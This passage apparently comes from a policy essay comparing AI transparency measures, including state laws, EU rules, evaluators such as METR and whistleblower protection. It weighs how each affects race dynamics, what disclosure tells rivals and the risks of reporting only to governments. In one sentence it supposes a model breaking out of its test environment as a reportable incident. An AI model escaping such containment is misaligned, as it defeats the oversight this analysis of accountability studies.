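| Illinois' SB 315, if signed | Perhaps, to auditors | Yes | Small | Yes, if audits go deep enough | A little |
| EU rules | To regulators, mostly after release | Yes | Small | Partly | A little |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably | Mostly | Could ease it | Yes | Somewhat |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Perhaps | Mostly | Could ease it | Yes, on agreed topics | A little |
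| White House accord | Depends on the auditors | Yes | Small so far | Depends on the auditors | Hardly |
| Public reports on automated research | Yes, if honest | Mostly | Could ease or sharpen it | A little | Somewhat |
| Whistleblower protection | Sometimes | Mostly | Small | Yes, through staff | Somewhat |
| Joint international project | To its members | Only if members don't leak | Eases it if the main rivals join | Members' experts can | Yes among members, less for everyone else |

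The laws require little technical detail, so they protect companies' methods well but are poor at revealing when one company has a lead. Evaluators do better because they can inspect a company's records and keep the details confidential. But an evaluator who works at several companies becomes an attractive target for spies and could accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another.

Most of these arrangements have little effect on a race because they don't limit how fast developers can go. If developers agreed to slow down, evaluators could help by checking that they had. A company has an incentive to lie about pausing its research, so its rivals would be more likely to believe an evaluator such as METR. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to confirm a pause at each.

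Voluntary arrangements may also burden the more careful companies. A developer that invites evaluators uses staff time on them and risks an embarrassing report, while a careless rival can refuse. A law that applies to every large developer avoids this problem within its jurisdiction. But the American state laws cannot reveal a secret project in China, and the European rules would not apply to one that sold nothing in Europe.

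### Telling rivals what is possible

The main objection to disclosing AI abilities is that rivals will learn what they could achieve and hurry to catch up, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. If an American company announced that its AI could now do all of its research, the Chinese government might spend heavily on the same goal, even if it had stolen nothing.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that companies usually announce new abilities eventually, so rivals would only get the news three to nine months sooner, if Kokotajlo's guess is right. The news would also matter less to rivals that expected it, and today's leading companies are already trying to automate AI research.

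This reply is weaker for an unexpected discovery, such as a cheap new method that makes an AI several times better at research. Fist and colleagues accept that some details of breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication if foreign companies lack comparable knowledge. A developer could show such a result to evaluators, who would publish only that the model had passed a danger threshold. Rivals would still learn something from that. But complete silence is also risky, because a government that can see nothing may assume the worst, as the United States did about Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

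### Telling only the government

Confidential reports avoid alerting foreign rivals, but they may benefit the officials who receive them more than the public. California's law exempts reports on internal use from public records requests. Under the FRONTIER Act, similar reports would go to the Commerce Department, and the NSA's tests of new models are classified. Officials could use this information to protect people, or to get exclusive use of a powerful model and decide which company to favour. Reporting a problem to officials would achieve nothing if they were helping a company's leaders hide it.

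Some confidentiality is justified. A full description of how a model broke out of its test environment, for example, might help someone attack the same systems before the developer fixed them. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymised incident totals, which should at least show the public whether incidents are becoming more common. Officials may also pass individual reports to the state legislature or the federal government.

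Sending the information to several authorities with different interests is safer than relying on one. California, for example, sued OpenAI less than two months after the White House settled for a voluntary accord. European regulators have less reason than American ones to protect an American company's lead. Evaluators who can publish without permission add another check, because officials can't suppress a warning that a group such as METR has already made public.

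That protection would be weakest if the federal government took over the leading project. The government could classify the work and remove the evaluators, and European regulators would have no product to examine. California's law already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a company could stop sending the state any information its contract required it to keep secret.
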